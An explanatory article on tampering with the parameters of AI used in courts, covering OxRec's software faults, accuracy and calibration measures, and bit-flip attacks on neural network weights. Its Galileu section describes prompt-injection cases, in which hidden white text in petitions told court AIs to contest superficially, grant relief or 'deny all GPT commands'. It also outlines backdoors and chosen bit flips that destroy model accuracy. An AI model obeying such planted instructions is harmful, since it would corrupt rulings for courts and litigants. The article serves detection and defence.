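# Tampering with the parameters of AI used in courts: effects on accuracy, detection and prevention

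## What a court's prediction model stores, and what counts as tampering

Courts, probation services and other public bodies use computer models to estimate whether a person will reoffend, to sort incoming cases, and to summarise files or draft rulings. Every such model calculates with stored numbers, called parameters or weights, which set how much each input counts. Before a model is used, someone tests and authorises it. The approved version is the exact set of parameters, code and settings that passed. Tampering is any deliberate, unauthorised change to that version.

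Changing a parameter rarely stops a program from running. A risk-scoring tool with one wrong number still produces a percentage, and a language model with altered weights may still write fluent legal prose. The judge or probation officer who relies on the output may not notice anything wrong, and the person it concerns has even less information for spotting an error.

### Three kinds of model

The smallest kind is the risk score. It takes a dozen or so facts about a person, such as age and number of earlier convictions, multiplies each by a parameter, adds the results to a starting constant and converts the total into a probability. In the common form known as logistic regression the calculation is

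$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

where the x's are the facts, the b's are the parameters and p is the probability of reoffending. OxRec, a score for people leaving prison, is about this size. All its parameters fit on one page, and a reader can tell what each one does: a positive number pushes the risk up, a negative one pulls it down. A few more stored numbers, the thresholds, turn the probability into a risk category such as low, medium or high.

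Brazil has good examples of the two larger kinds but not of this one. In its *Resolução nº 615* (2025), the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the country's courts, forbids them to base rulings on tools that assess people's traits or behaviour to predict crime.

A text classifier assigns labels to documents. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court has used a classifier called Victor since 2018, according to Sagin's article for the Mato Grosso bar association, *Quando a petição vira armadilha*. Victor sorts constitutional appeals by "general repercussion" theme, meaning the legal issues that the court treats as important beyond the parties. The simplest classifiers store one weight per word for each label, add up the weights of the words in a document, and pick the label with the highest total. With 20,000 words and 30 labels, such a classifier has 600,000 weights. Neural network classifiers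 pass the numbers through several layers of calculation, and nobody can read a meaning from a single weight.

Large language models have billions of weights. The program cuts a text into small pieces, uses the weights to calculate a probability for every piece that could come next, picks one and repeats. Nobody can identify the weight that governs how the model treats an overtime claim. Galileu, an assistant that organises case material and helps judges draft rulings, uses a model of this kind. A regional labour court in southern Brazil developed it, and labour courts now use it nationally. A court assistant also depends on settings outside the weights: which model it calls, the standing instructions placed before each request, and how random the choice of words is. Somebody who edits the standing instructions can change every draft without changing a weight, so the approved version has to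 include these settings.

### Measuring what a model gets right

Suppose a probation service scores ten people and follows them for two years. Someone has lowered one of the model's parameters, the starting constant, by 0.69, which halves everyone's predicted odds of reoffending. The service labels a predicted risk under 20% low, 20% to 49% medium, and 50% or more high. It treats "high" as a prediction that the person will reoffend. All the figures are invented.

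| Person | Approved model | Altered model | Reoffended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10%, low | 5%, low | no |
| 2 | 15%, low | 8%, low | no |
| 3 | 20%, medium | 11%, low | no |
| 4 | 25%, medium | 14%, low | yes |
| 5 | 30%, medium | 18%, low | no |
| 6 | 50%, high | 33%, medium | no |
| 7 | 55%, high | 38%, medium | yes |
| 8 | 60%, high | 43%, medium | no |
| 9 | 65%, high | 48%, medium | yes |
| 10 | 70%, high | 54%, high | yes |

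Accuracy is how often predictions match what later happens, or what a correct decision would have been. The approved and altered models are both right about seven people in ten, but their mistakes affect different people. The approved model misses one reoffender and wrongly flags two people who do not reoffend, while the altered model misses three reoffenders and wrongly flags nobody.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Four reoffenders and six others make 24 pairs, and the reoffender has the higher score in 20 of them, so the AUC is 20/24, or 0.83. The altered model has the same AUC, because lowering the constant lowers every score without changing their order.

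Calibration does reveal the change. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed rates, so that of people given 20%, about 20 in 100 reoffend. The approved model's probabilities average 40%, and four people in ten reoffended. The altered model's average is 27%. (Ten people are far too few for a real calibration check, which would also compare predicted and observed rates within bands of risk.)

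Agreement with the approved version is the share of cases in which the running model gives the same output as the approved one. Here the two models put only three of the ten people in the same category and give none of them the same percentage, so any agreement figure must be reported with the output it refers to. Agreement has a large practical advantage over the other measures because it can be computed without knowing outcomes. A court can compute it in an afternoon, while measuring accuracy on reoffending takes years. But agreement does not show whether the approved model was any good.

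Accuracy is harder to define for systems that write text. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) explain in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* that a tool which sorts requests for legal advice by area of law can be checked against lawyers' labels, whereas a legal filing has no single correct version. The same is true of most of a draft ruling. In these cases, it is often more practical to measure how closely a system's output agrees with that of its approved version, provided both receive the same inputs. Kapoor and colleagues cite work in which just reordering the examples in a prompt, the text given to a model as its task, changed performance by double-digit percentage points.

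### Changes and errors that are not tampering

An authorised update can change far more parameters than a saboteur would. Sagin describes how LexIA, the assistant of the state court in Mato Grosso, allows the court to exchange the underlying model, for instance Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Gemini 3. That replaces every weight at once, but it is legitimate if the responsible body has tested and approved the new combination. The CNJ resolution treats retraining and later modification as ordinary stages in a system's life. A change is tampering if it lacks approval, even when the person making it has authorised access. An administrator who is allowed to open the settings but quietly changes a threshold at a colleague's request has therefore tampered with the model.

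A parameter can also be wrong from the start. For example, someone might type 3.5 instead of 0.35 when copying a formula into the software, and the testers might miss it. The running model then agrees with the approved version in every case, because the approved version contains the mistake. The same happens if someone sabotages the training data before approval. Comparing the running model with the approved version won't expose either problem, so somebody has to check the approved version itself, against its source or against real outcomes.

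Tampering differs from accidental corruption only in intent, and both leave the same traces. Corruption can occur when a disk fails, a copy is interrupted, or a bit flip changes one stored binary digit from 0 to 1 or back. A single flip can turn a threshold of 20 (00010100 in binary) into 52 (00110100). A hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, changes if any bit of the file changes, so it can reveal that a file has changed but not whether the change was deliberate. To establish intent, an investigator needs logs and some idea of who had access.

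Calibration can also worsen without any change to the model. If a new treatment programme cuts reoffending, people to whom the model assigns a 20% risk may start to reoffend at a rate of 12%. Calibration worsens, and accuracy may too, but the model's hash still matches that of the approved version and its predictions are identical. An auditor who looked only at outcomes could easily mistake this for tampering.

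### Manipulated inputs: the Galileu case

In practice, people are most likely to confuse a changed model with a doctored document. In May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, ruled on a worker's claim for about R$842,500 in severance, overtime and hazard pay. The petition contained an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for any artificial intelligence to contest the petition superficially and not to challenge the documents, whatever other command it received.

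The trick, known as prompt injection, works because most AI systems read a PDF by extracting the characters stored in the file, as Sagin explains. The characters' colour, size and position on the page hardly matter. Anyone can reproduce the effect by copying a whole page into a plain text editor, where the white sentence appears in black. A system that recognises letters from an image of the page would miss the hidden text, but few court systems work that way when the file already contains text.

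Galileu's developer, the labour court of the 4th Region, published an account that the AI Incident Database's *Galileo* (2026) reproduces in English. According to that account, Galileu detected the hidden passage, alerted the user and excluded the passage from further processing, and the judge examined the text himself before deciding anything. Sagin says instead that the judge noticed formal anomalies in the document and exposed the text by changing the font colour. He adds that, judging by public documentation, Brazilian court systems generally rely on human review and logs, with no automatic filter. The developer has an obvious interest in crediting its tool, but 张 (2026), in *AI“隐形欺诈”挑战司法程序*, retelling a report by the Spanish newspaper El País, also says the system flagged the text.

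Galileu may not have been the main target. Defendants contest petitions and challenge their documents, so the sentence reads most naturally as a trap for the other side's AI, though Sagin allows for both readings. The employer never filed a defence, and the hidden command had no effect. The judge still fined the claimant's lawyers, jointly, 10% of the value of the claim, or roughly R$84,250 (Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* puts it at $16,000). He reasoned that the offence was complete once the lawyers had filed the document, whether or not any AI followed the command.

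Other courts have since found hidden prompts too. BBC News Brasil's *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (2026) describes a petition against a bank in São Paulo with white text instructing any AI agent to grant free legal aid and urgent relief, and to summon the defendant. It also reports cases in Minas Gerais and Paraíba and an internal investigation at the Superior Court of Justice. The OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) reports that a Bahia labour court sanctioned a lawyer for another attempt on Galileu. Ferreira Júnior's *Moraes multa advogado por incluir comando oculto em petição para burlar IA* (2026) reports that in October Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Federal Court fined a lawyer over a hidden instruction to "deny all GPT commands". CIJMG (2026), a technical note from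 the Minas Gerais courts' intelligence centre, classes hidden prompts as procedural fraud, and CNJ (2026) describes early work on a national security programme against them.

All of this is deliberate, and some of it might have changed a ruling, but none of it is tampering with a model. As 张 puts it, the attacker targets the text the AI has to read and leaves the model itself alone. The petition did not change Galileu's weights, and a hash of its files would have been the same before and after.

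A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that alters its output only for inputs with a particular feature, such as an odd phrase in a petition. From outside, this kind of tampering looks very similar to a petition whose text misleads an unaltered model, because in both cases an investigator finds strange text in the file and a strange result. To tell them apart, the investigator can run the same petition through a clean copy of the approved version, with the same settings. If the strange result comes back, the document caused it. If it stays away over repeated runs, the running model may have been tampered with.

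### Where someone could change the numbers

The lawyers in Parauapebas could give input to the court's AI only through a document. Changing a parameter requires access to a place where a copy of it is stored.

| Place | What a change there affects | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | The weights, from the next time the program loads them | Developers, system administrators, staff who restore backups |
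| Settings table | Thresholds, standing instructions, often all the parameters of a risk score | Application and database administrators, sometimes office managers |
| Registry (the store from which courts download models) | Every court that downloads the altered version | The registry's operators, developers with upload rights |
| Container image (the stored package of a program with everything it needs to run) | Every machine that starts from that package | Engineers who build the package, anyone with the build system's passwords |
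| Working memory | The copy in use, while the file on disk stays intact | Administrators of the machine, an intruder who exploits a software flaw |
| Vendor's server | Anything, out of the court's sight | The vendor's staff and its hosting company |

An intruder who steals a password from one of these groups gains that group's access. The settings table deserves more attention than it usually gets, because changing a threshold there takes no knowledge of machine learning. A bad upload to a shared registry could spread well beyond the court that made it. Brazil's courts share one called Sinapses, which the CNJ resolution defines as a system to store, test, train, distribute and audit models. The court's position is weakest when the model runs on a vendor's server. When LexIA sends a request to Claude or Gemini, the court has a model name and a contract, but no model file to hash.

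There is no confirmed public case of someone deliberately changing the weights of a court's model. This is only mildly reassuring, because such a change can be hard to detect. In 2026, the court found the white text in the 2025 São Paulo petition because the letters were still in the file for anyone who looked. By contrast, an altered weight looks like any other number, and a court that kept no approved copy has nothing to compare it with. Evidence about the effects is therefore indirect. It comes from risk scores such as OxRec, where anyone with the formula can recompute the result of a wrong parameter; from experiments in which researchers deliberately alter neural networks; and from other court software, such as the Bulgarian system that allocates cases to judges.

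## Working out the effect of a wrong parameter in a risk score

The Dutch probation service has used OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, since 2018. Staff enter thirteen facts about a suspect or convicted person, such as age, employment and drug misuse. The resulting percentages and risk categories go into the advice that prosecutors and judges read. In 2025 the Justice and Security Inspectorate checked the program code against the published formula. Its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), states that the service had never applied OxRec correctly, although it used the tool about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

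Fazel, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *The prediction of violent reoffending on release from prison*, derived the parameters from the records of 37,100 prisoners released in Sweden and tested them on another 10,226. Before the Dutch service adopted the tool, some of the same researchers tried it on 9,072 people released from Dutch prisons and 6,329 on probation, and found that it predicted far too much reoffending. Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, therefore rescaled it, using a separate formula for each group because the two reoffend at different rates.

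The Inspectorate found three faults in the software:

- It applied the detainee formula to non-detainees and the non-detainee formula to detainees.
- It classed people detained for less than six months as non-detainees. Because of the swap they then received the detainee formula, which was the right one for them, so two faults cancelled out.
- In the calculation for general reoffending (any new offence, violent or not), the parameter for drug misuse was 0.512. The published value is 0.571.

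The service had also deliberately left out two variables of the Swedish model. It dropped migration background because using it would have breached the constitution's ban on discrimination, and it dropped severe mental illness, such as psychosis, because the Dutch data contained nothing on it.

These were errors, and nothing in the Inspectorate's findings suggests tampering. The version history, the code and the design documents show that all three faults were in the software from the day it went live, so a hash would not have revealed them.

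### The survival formula

OxRec does not use the logistic formula. It is a Cox model, a type of regression that medical researchers use to predict how long patients survive, and here "surviving" means not reoffending. The formula is

$$P = 1 - S^{\exp(\text{score})}, \qquad \text{score} = a\,(c + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k)$$

P is the probability of reoffending within a set period. S is the model's estimate of the share of people with a score of zero who will not reoffend in that period. The b's and x's mean the same as in the logistic formula. The slope a and the constant c belong to the Dutch version. The slope shrinks the influence of all the facts by the same proportion, and the constant stands in for the missing information on migration background.

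The hazard is the rate at which people who have not yet reoffended do so. A score of zero leaves it at its baseline, and S is the chance that a person with that score does not reoffend. For other scores, the model multiplies the baseline hazard by exp(score), which raises S to the power exp(score). If S is 0.4450, a person with a score of zero has a 55.5% risk. For somebody with twice that hazard, the chance of not reoffending is 0.4450 squared, or 0.198, so the risk is 80.2%.

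Fazel and colleagues give these values for general reoffending within two years:

| | Detainees | Non-detainees |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.4450 | 0.5612 |
| Slope a | 0.8604 | 0.7741 |
| Constant c | −0.0392 | −0.0392 |
| Counts length of detention? | yes | no |

A predicted general risk below 30% is low, 30% to 50% is medium, and above 50% is high. For violent reoffending, the boundaries are 10% and 30%.

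### One wrong parameter, worked through

To find out what a wrong parameter does to somebody's prediction, one does not need the rest of that person's file. Suppose the error changes the score by d. The new chance of not reoffending is then the old one raised to the power exp(d):

$$1 - P_{\text{new}} = (1 - P_{\text{old}})^{\exp(d)}$$

For a yes-or-no fact such as drug misuse, d is the error in the parameter times the slope. (For a fact like age, it also has to be multiplied by the value entered.)

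The drug parameter was too low by 0.059. In the detainee formula, d is −0.059 × 0.8604, or −0.0508, so the model multiplies the hazard by exp(−0.0508) = 0.951. If a drug user's correct risk is 31%, the chance of not reoffending is 0.69. Raising 0.69 to the power 0.951 gives 0.703, so the software shows a risk of 29.7% and the category drops from medium to low. A correct risk of 51% becomes 49.2%, which moves the person from high to medium. With the non-detainee slope, the multiplier is 0.955 and the risks become 29.8% and 49.4%, so the categories change there too. The Swedish formula has no slope, so using it by mistake would give a multiplier of exp(−0.059) = 0.943 and slightly larger drops, to 29.5% and 49.0%.

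Few people are that close to a boundary. Under the detainee formula, the error changes the category only for drug users whose correct risk is between 30% and 31.3% or between 50% and 51.8%. It can't move anybody's percentage by more than about 1.9 points, but even a change that small can affect a probation officer's judgement. In a training podcast that the Inspectorate quotes, a speaker suggests that when OxRec gives "low" and the officer thinks "medium", the officer should check whether the percentage is only one or two points short of medium and adjust their professional judgement accordingly.

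The same calculation works for changes that nobody made. The table puts the real error beside three invented ones, all in the detainee formulas.

| Change | Hazard multiplied by | Correct risk | Risk shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug misuse, 0.571 to 0.512 (the real error) | 0.951 | 51%, high | 49.2%, medium |
| Drug misuse, 0.571 to 0 | 0.612 | 51%, high | 35.4%, medium |
| Drug misuse, 0.571 to 5.71 | 83 | 10%, low | over 99.9%, high |
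| Female sex, −1.364 to +1.364 (violent reoffending) | 8.05 | 5%, low | 33.8%, high |

Someone would probably have noticed a misplaced decimal point within days, because nearly every drug user would have scored close to 100%. The lost minus sign is harder to notice. It affects only women, who were 6% of the released prisoners in the Dutch study, and a probation officer who sees few women might take 34% for an ordinary result. The value 0.512 looks as plausible as 0.571, and no officer could have noticed the error from the output.

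### What the swap did

The swap was a much bigger error. The next table shows the two-year general risk that each formula gives for the same sum of facts, which is everything inside the formula's brackets, including the constant.

| Sum of facts | Detainee formula | Non-detainee formula |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 33.4%, medium | 26.7%, low |
| −0.4 | 43.7%, medium | 34.5%, medium |
| 0 | 55.5%, high | 43.9%, medium |
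| 0.4 | 68.1%, high | 54.5%, high |

The gaps are about 7 to 14 percentage points, several times larger than any the drug parameter could cause. Non-detainees received the figures in the middle column instead of those on the right, and the reverse happened to people detained for six months or more.

The wrong parameter also shifted the effective boundaries between risk categories, although the thresholds themselves were unchanged. The intended boundaries are 30% for "medium" and 50% for "high". A non-detainee was shown as medium at a correct risk of about 24% and as high at about 40%, while a long-term detainee had to reach a correct risk of roughly 38% to be shown as medium and 63% to be shown as high. The service was in effect stricter for people who had not been in prison than for those who had.

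(The figures for long-term detainees are probably a little too extreme. The non-detainee formula also ignores length of detention. In the Swedish data longer imprisonment went with less violent reoffending, and if that holds for offences in general, dropping the length pushed these people's predictions back up somewhat.)

The "high" label for non-detainees is especially odd. In the Dutch validation, very few non-detainees had a predicted general risk above 50%, and Fazel and colleagues called that threshold "not useful" for them. If the formulas had not been swapped, probation officers should hardly ever have seen a non-detainee in the high category.

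The swap mattered less for violent reoffending because the two formulas give closer results. At a sum of zero, the detainee formula gives 21.9% and the non-detainee formula gives 18.3%.

### The Inspectorate's simulation

The Inspectorate generated every possible combination of answers to OxRec's questions, more than 2.9 million, rather than recalculating real cases. It computed each prediction twice. The first calculation used the published parameters, the Dutch rescaling, the right formula for each group and all the variables, including the two that the service had left out. The second reproduced the service's software, including its faults and omissions. The Inspectorate then compared the percentages and categories from the two calculations.

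| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations with risk underestimated | 75% | 58% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Largest errors | over 15 points | about 5 points |
| Same category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The risk category changed in about 21% of input combinations for general reoffending and 6% for violent reoffending. Comparing categories across combinations is a good way to find out whether software errors matter, because it needs no personal data or follow-up period and covers rare combinations that a sample of files would miss. However, these percentages count combinations rather than people, so the 21% should not be read as the share of people whose category would change.

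The Inspectorate says in its summary that OxRec would have reached another category in about 21% of "cases". These cases are combinations of answers, and each counts equally however many people it describes. Half of all combinations describe women, and a married woman with a high income and a drug problem counts as much as an unmarried man on a low income, who is far more typical of the people in the files. The real number of wrong categories a year could therefore be higher or lower than the roughly 9,000 obtained by multiplying 21% by 43,500.

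Equal weighting may even have turned the overall direction of the error around. OxRec has four answers for length of detention, and three of them are six months or longer. Among combinations that describe detainees, then, three quarters belong to the people whose risk the swap understated. Real prison populations look quite different: in the Dutch validation 76% of released prisoners had served less than six months, and the software gave people like them the right formula. Applied to all 15,401 people in that study, the swap would have overstated the risk of the 41% who were non-detainees, left 45% alone, and understated the risk of about 13%. (The length of detention is missing for the remaining 1%.)

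Today's caseload has a different mix of people, and the other faults also change the predictions. But the caseload includes suspects whom no court has convicted, and many of them have presumably not spent six months in detention. The Inspectorate's statement that correct software would mostly have given higher estimates is true of the combinations it used. For the people the service assessed, I would not be surprised if correct software had mostly given lower estimates.

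The figure also combines the software faults with the two missing variables, which are a different sort of problem. Both variables were already missing from the Dutch version that Fazel and colleagues validated, so their omission is part of what this reference calls the approved version. The simulation compares the software with a model that uses migration background, which the service could not lawfully have run. In the Swedish data, immigrants reoffended somewhat less than others. The Dutch constant includes 30.75% of the immigrant parameter for everybody, matching the share of immigrants among the Swedish prisoners. If a person's risk would be 40% with the variable included, the detainee formula gives 39.0% if they have no migration background and 42.4% if they do. The simulation counts these differences as errors, even though they result from a decision to avoid discrimination.

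Leaving out severe mental illness is harder to defend. The program gives staff no box to tick for it and treats everyone as free of it, so people with psychosis get too low a score. In Fazel and colleagues' list of Dutch formulas, the note on this omission appears only with those for violent reoffending, which suggests that the omission contributes little or nothing to the 21%. The Inspectorate did not publish separate results for each fault, but rerunning the simulation with one fault at a time would show how much each contributed.

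Finally, the simulation measures only agreement with the intended model. It contains no data on who reoffended, so it cannot show how much the faults reduced accuracy. The intended model also has weaknesses. Its parameters are based on Swedish prisoners released between 2001 and 2009, and the Inspectorate found that the Dutch service defines eleven of the thirteen variables differently. In Sweden, for instance, only people with paid work counted as employed, while the Dutch service also counts people who volunteer or care for children. Correct software would have given the predictions that the researchers tested, but those predictions could still be wrong about many people.

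A changed risk category does not automatically change the sentence. Probation officers' final judgements matched OxRec's in 78% of cases, but the officers might have reached many of the same judgements without it. The Inspectorate did not study the effect on advice or rulings. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie* (2026), the government says it knows of no one who demonstrably received an unjustly heavier punishment.

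### Why AUC can miss the change

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it did not reveal the lowered constant in the ten-person example. Yet a service checking OxRec against real outcomes would probably start with AUC, which validation studies usually put first.

In the survival formula, changing S or the slope a also changes the predictions without reordering them, as long as the slope stays positive. The Dutch rescaling is an example. A person whose facts add up to zero before the constant is added has a two-year general risk of 71% under the Swedish formula, 54% under the Dutch formula for detainees and 43% under the one for non-detainees. Rescaling does not change the order of the predictions within each group or the AUC, so the AUC alone would not have shown a need to rescale.

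Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, tested OxRec on 1,770 people and found an AUC of 0.71, close to the 0.68 for violent reoffending by released prisoners in the Netherlands. But the original model predicted too little reoffending in England, whereas it predicted far too much in the Netherlands.

The wrong drug parameter changes the order slightly because it lowers only drug users' scores. A drug user and a non-user switch places only if the drug user was ahead by less than 0.059 in the sum of facts. Two people that close have nearly the same predicted risk, so some switches improve the order and others worsen it, and AUC barely changes.

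The swapped formulas take more working out, because the answer depends on whom one compares.

**Among non-detainees,** the swap sends everyone through the detainee formula, which raises their predictions without reordering them, provided that the software enters the same length of detention for all of them. If the service had repeated the Dutch validation with its faulty program, this group's AUC for general reoffending would therefore still have been 0.67.

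**Among detainees,** the order changes. The swap alone would have changed it, because the wrong formula leaves out length of detention, so two people who differ only in time served get identical predictions instead of different ones. The second fault changes the order further by applying the formula that gives higher predictions to short-term detainees and the one that gives lower predictions to long-term detainees. In a population like that of the Dutch study, about a third of random pairs would include one short-term and one long-term detainee, and in some of those the order would flip.

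The swap has its largest effect on comparisons between the two groups. For example, the correct risk is 55.5% for a long-term detainee whose facts add up to 0, and 49.1% for a non-detainee whose facts add up to 0.2. After the swap, leaving length of detention aside, the detainee gets 43.9% and the non-detainee 61.8%, which reverses their order. An AUC computed over everyone together would reflect some of these reversals. But Fazel and colleagues reported AUC separately for each group, which is sensible when the groups have separate formulas, and those figures don't include comparisons between the groups.

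Checking calibration separately for each group would have exposed the swap. In the Dutch study, 28% of non-detainees and 44% of released prisoners committed a new offence within two years. The swap changes both a correct 28% for a non-detainee and a correct 44% for a long-term detainee to 35%. This nearly erases a difference that still exists. EenVandaag's *Hoe werken tijdens celstraf ervoor zorgt dat gevangenen later minder snel opnieuw* (2026) reports that almost half of former prisoners come into contact with the justice system again within two years, compared with about 34% of people given community service or probation supervision. A single average over the whole caseload could hide the problem, because the overestimates and underestimates partly cancel.

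The developers, Fazel and colleagues, wrote in the original Swedish study that AUCs are "insensitive to changes in model performance", and they also reported calibration and error rates. De Keijser and Van Wingerden (2025), in *Het onzekere risico en de beslissing van de rechter*, add that correct low-risk predictions have a disproportionate influence on AUC, while courts mostly act on the high-risk ones. They want judges to see how much more often the label "high" goes to people who reoffend than to people who do not. In the Dutch validation for released prisoners and general reoffending, 50% of those who reoffended and 26% of those who did not were labelled "high", a ratio of about 1.9. An error that shifts the effective threshold can change this ratio even if AUC stays the same. Judges seldom receive such figures, according to De Keijser and Van Wingerden, so a court would have had little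 chance of noticing a change.

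## Working out the effect of changed weights in a neural network

Anyone with a calculator and OxRec's published formula can work out how a wrong parameter changes a person's prediction. A neural network has too many weights for that. The effect of a fault on one weight is easy to calculate, but the change then passes through dozens of layers, and nobody can tell from the weight's new value alone how it will affect a label or a draft ruling. Researchers therefore alter weights on purpose, run the damaged model on test questions and count the mistakes. The damage depends a great deal on which bit changes and on whether someone chose that bit or it changed at random.

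### What one flipped bit does to a weight

Many models store each weight in 16 bits, in a format called FP16 that works like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign s, five bits hold an exponent e, and ten hold a fraction m. The weight is

$$w = (-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-15} \times \left(1 + \frac{m}{1024}\right)$$

A weight of 0.5 has an exponent of 14 (01110 in binary) and a fraction of zero. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) uses this weight to show that flipping some bits changes a weight much more than flipping others. The table adds the bits that the paper leaves out.

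| Bit that flips | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Exponent, top bit | 32,768 |
| Exponent, second bit | 0.00195 |
| Exponent, third bit | 0.03125 |
| Exponent, fourth bit | 0.125 |
| Exponent, last bit | 1 |
| Fraction, top bit | 0.75 |
| Fraction, last bit | about 0.5005 |

Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2 to the power 16, or 65,536. This bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, and most weights in a trained network are well inside that range, so a flip nearly always makes the weight enormous. Even a tiny weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. (A weight between 1 and 2 becomes infinity or an invalid number, and the program may then crash or produce nonsense.)

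The other bits are much less dangerous. An exponent bit that goes from 1 to 0 shrinks the weight towards zero, so the error is smaller than the weight. A sign flip produces an error of twice the weight. A flip in the fraction changes the weight by at most half its value.

Language models often use another 16-bit format, BF16, which has eight exponent bits and only seven for the fraction. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, work out what a flip does there. If the exponent bits are numbered from 0 at the low end, flipping bit p multiplies or divides the weight by

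$$2^{(2^p)}$$

For the top bit, p is 7 and the factor is 2¹²⁸, so a weight of 0.5 becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

Storing weights as 8-bit integers limits the damage a flipped bit can do. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes the usual method, in which each weight equals a scale s times a whole number q from −128 to 127. If s is 0.01 and q is 50 (00110010 in binary), the weight is 0.50. Flipping the last bit changes q to 51 and the weight to 0.51. Flipping the top bit, which counts for −128, changes q to −78 and the weight to −0.78. No single flip can change a weight by more than 128 times the scale, which is 1.28 here. Programs normally set the scale so that q is near 127 for the largest weight in a group, so the largest possible error from one flip is about the size of that weight.

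However, each group of weights shares a scale, which is usually a floating-point number. Flipping a bit in the scale's exponent would rescale the whole group, so the bound holds only for faults in the integers.

The effect of a weight error also depends on the value the weight is multiplied by. A layer multiplies each incoming value by a weight and adds up the products, so the same error changes the sum more when the incoming value is larger. If a weight of 0.5 jumps to 32,768 and the incoming value is 0.2, the product goes from 0.1 to more than 6,500 and dwarfs the rest of the sum. Small errors can matter too where the incoming value is unusually large. In a small language model called OPT-125M, Liu and Chen found one channel that carried values of around 6, while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The same weight error changes the sum at least 30 times as much in that channel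 as it typically does in its neighbours.

### One flipped bit in an image classifier

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) gave the best-known demonstration on real hardware in *GPUHammer*. They used an effect called Rowhammer, in which a program repeatedly reads certain rows of a memory chip at high speed, causing an electrical disturbance that can flip bits in nearby rows belonging to another program. They attacked an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation graphics card, with its error-correcting memory switched off.

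The card was running five image classifiers with FP16 weights: AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3. Each sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the model's first choice is right, and random guessing would score 0.1%.

| Bit that flips | Average of five models | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.26% | 80.26% |
| Top exponent bit, first memory location | 0.08% | 0.08% |
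| Top exponent bit, second memory location | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Last fraction bit | 71.24% | 80.24% |
| A middle fraction bit | 71.24% | 80.24% |

Flipping one of the hundreds of millions of bits in ResNet50 was enough to reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing. Flipping a fraction bit in the same way on the same card lowered its accuracy by 0.02 points.

These results are worst cases, because Lin and colleagues made 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight, and reported the most damaging. But with the first top-exponent flip, the most damaging of just two attempts removed 20% of a model's accuracy on average, and the most damaging of eight removed more than 99%. So a top-exponent flip in a randomly chosen weight may do little, but the chance of severe damage is far from negligible.

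### Random and chosen flips in language models

Faults in a memory chip hit bits more or less at random. To measure the effect on language models, Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one random bit at a time in three models with about 4 to 9 billion weights, and repeated this ten times for every test question. When they flipped a bit in a weight while the model was processing the prompt, average accuracy fell from 83.71% to 82.05% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 42.43% to 38.23% on HumanEval, which asks for short computer programs.

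A loss of two to four points sounds like mild, even wear. It is closer to a lottery. Huang and colleagues also tested the bit positions separately, this time flipping bits in the intermediate values that a model calculates instead of in its weights. In Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, a flip in the top exponent bit cut BoolQ accuracy from 84% to 62.79%, a loss of about 21 points. A random flip in a 16-bit number lands on that bit one time in 16, and a sixteenth of 21 is 1.3. The measured average loss from random flips in those values was also 1.3 points. One bit position is therefore enough to account for the entire average. (At the other positions accuracy ranged from 80% to 93%. The upper figure is better than the undamaged model's, so part of that spread must be noise.)

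Ko and colleagues saw the same pattern in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that uses BF16 numbers. They flipped only top exponent bits, about 1.5 per trial, and in 10 of 100 trials accuracy fell close to 25%, the score expected from guessing on a four-choice test. Nearly all of their flips must have hit intermediate values, because the experiment involved 156 billion intermediate values and about a billion weights. A damaged weight is likely to do more harm than a damaged intermediate value, because it stays wrong for every word the model reads or writes until someone reloads the file.

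Someone who can choose which bit to flip does not have to rely on chance. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) compared random and chosen sign flips in the same part of three reasoning models, using 50 mathematics problems.

| Model | Undamaged | After random sign flips | After chosen sign flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78% | 70% (27 flips) | 0% (2 flips) |
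| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 80% (100 flips) | about 4% (28 flips) |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | 94% | 92% (100 flips) | 0% (17 flips) |

Each of the 50 problems counts for two percentage points, so Nemotron's loss under random flips amounts to one extra mistake. The gap between the last two columns is far too large to be due to chance.

Exponent flips did more damage. Flipping one chosen top exponent bit reduced all three models to 0%, and even one random flip left Qwen3-30B-A3B with 6%. That 6% is much worse than any of Huang and colleagues' averages. It comes from a weight that stayed damaged throughout long chains of reasoning, where each wrong word affects the next. But it is the result of a single flip, and another random weight might have given a milder result.

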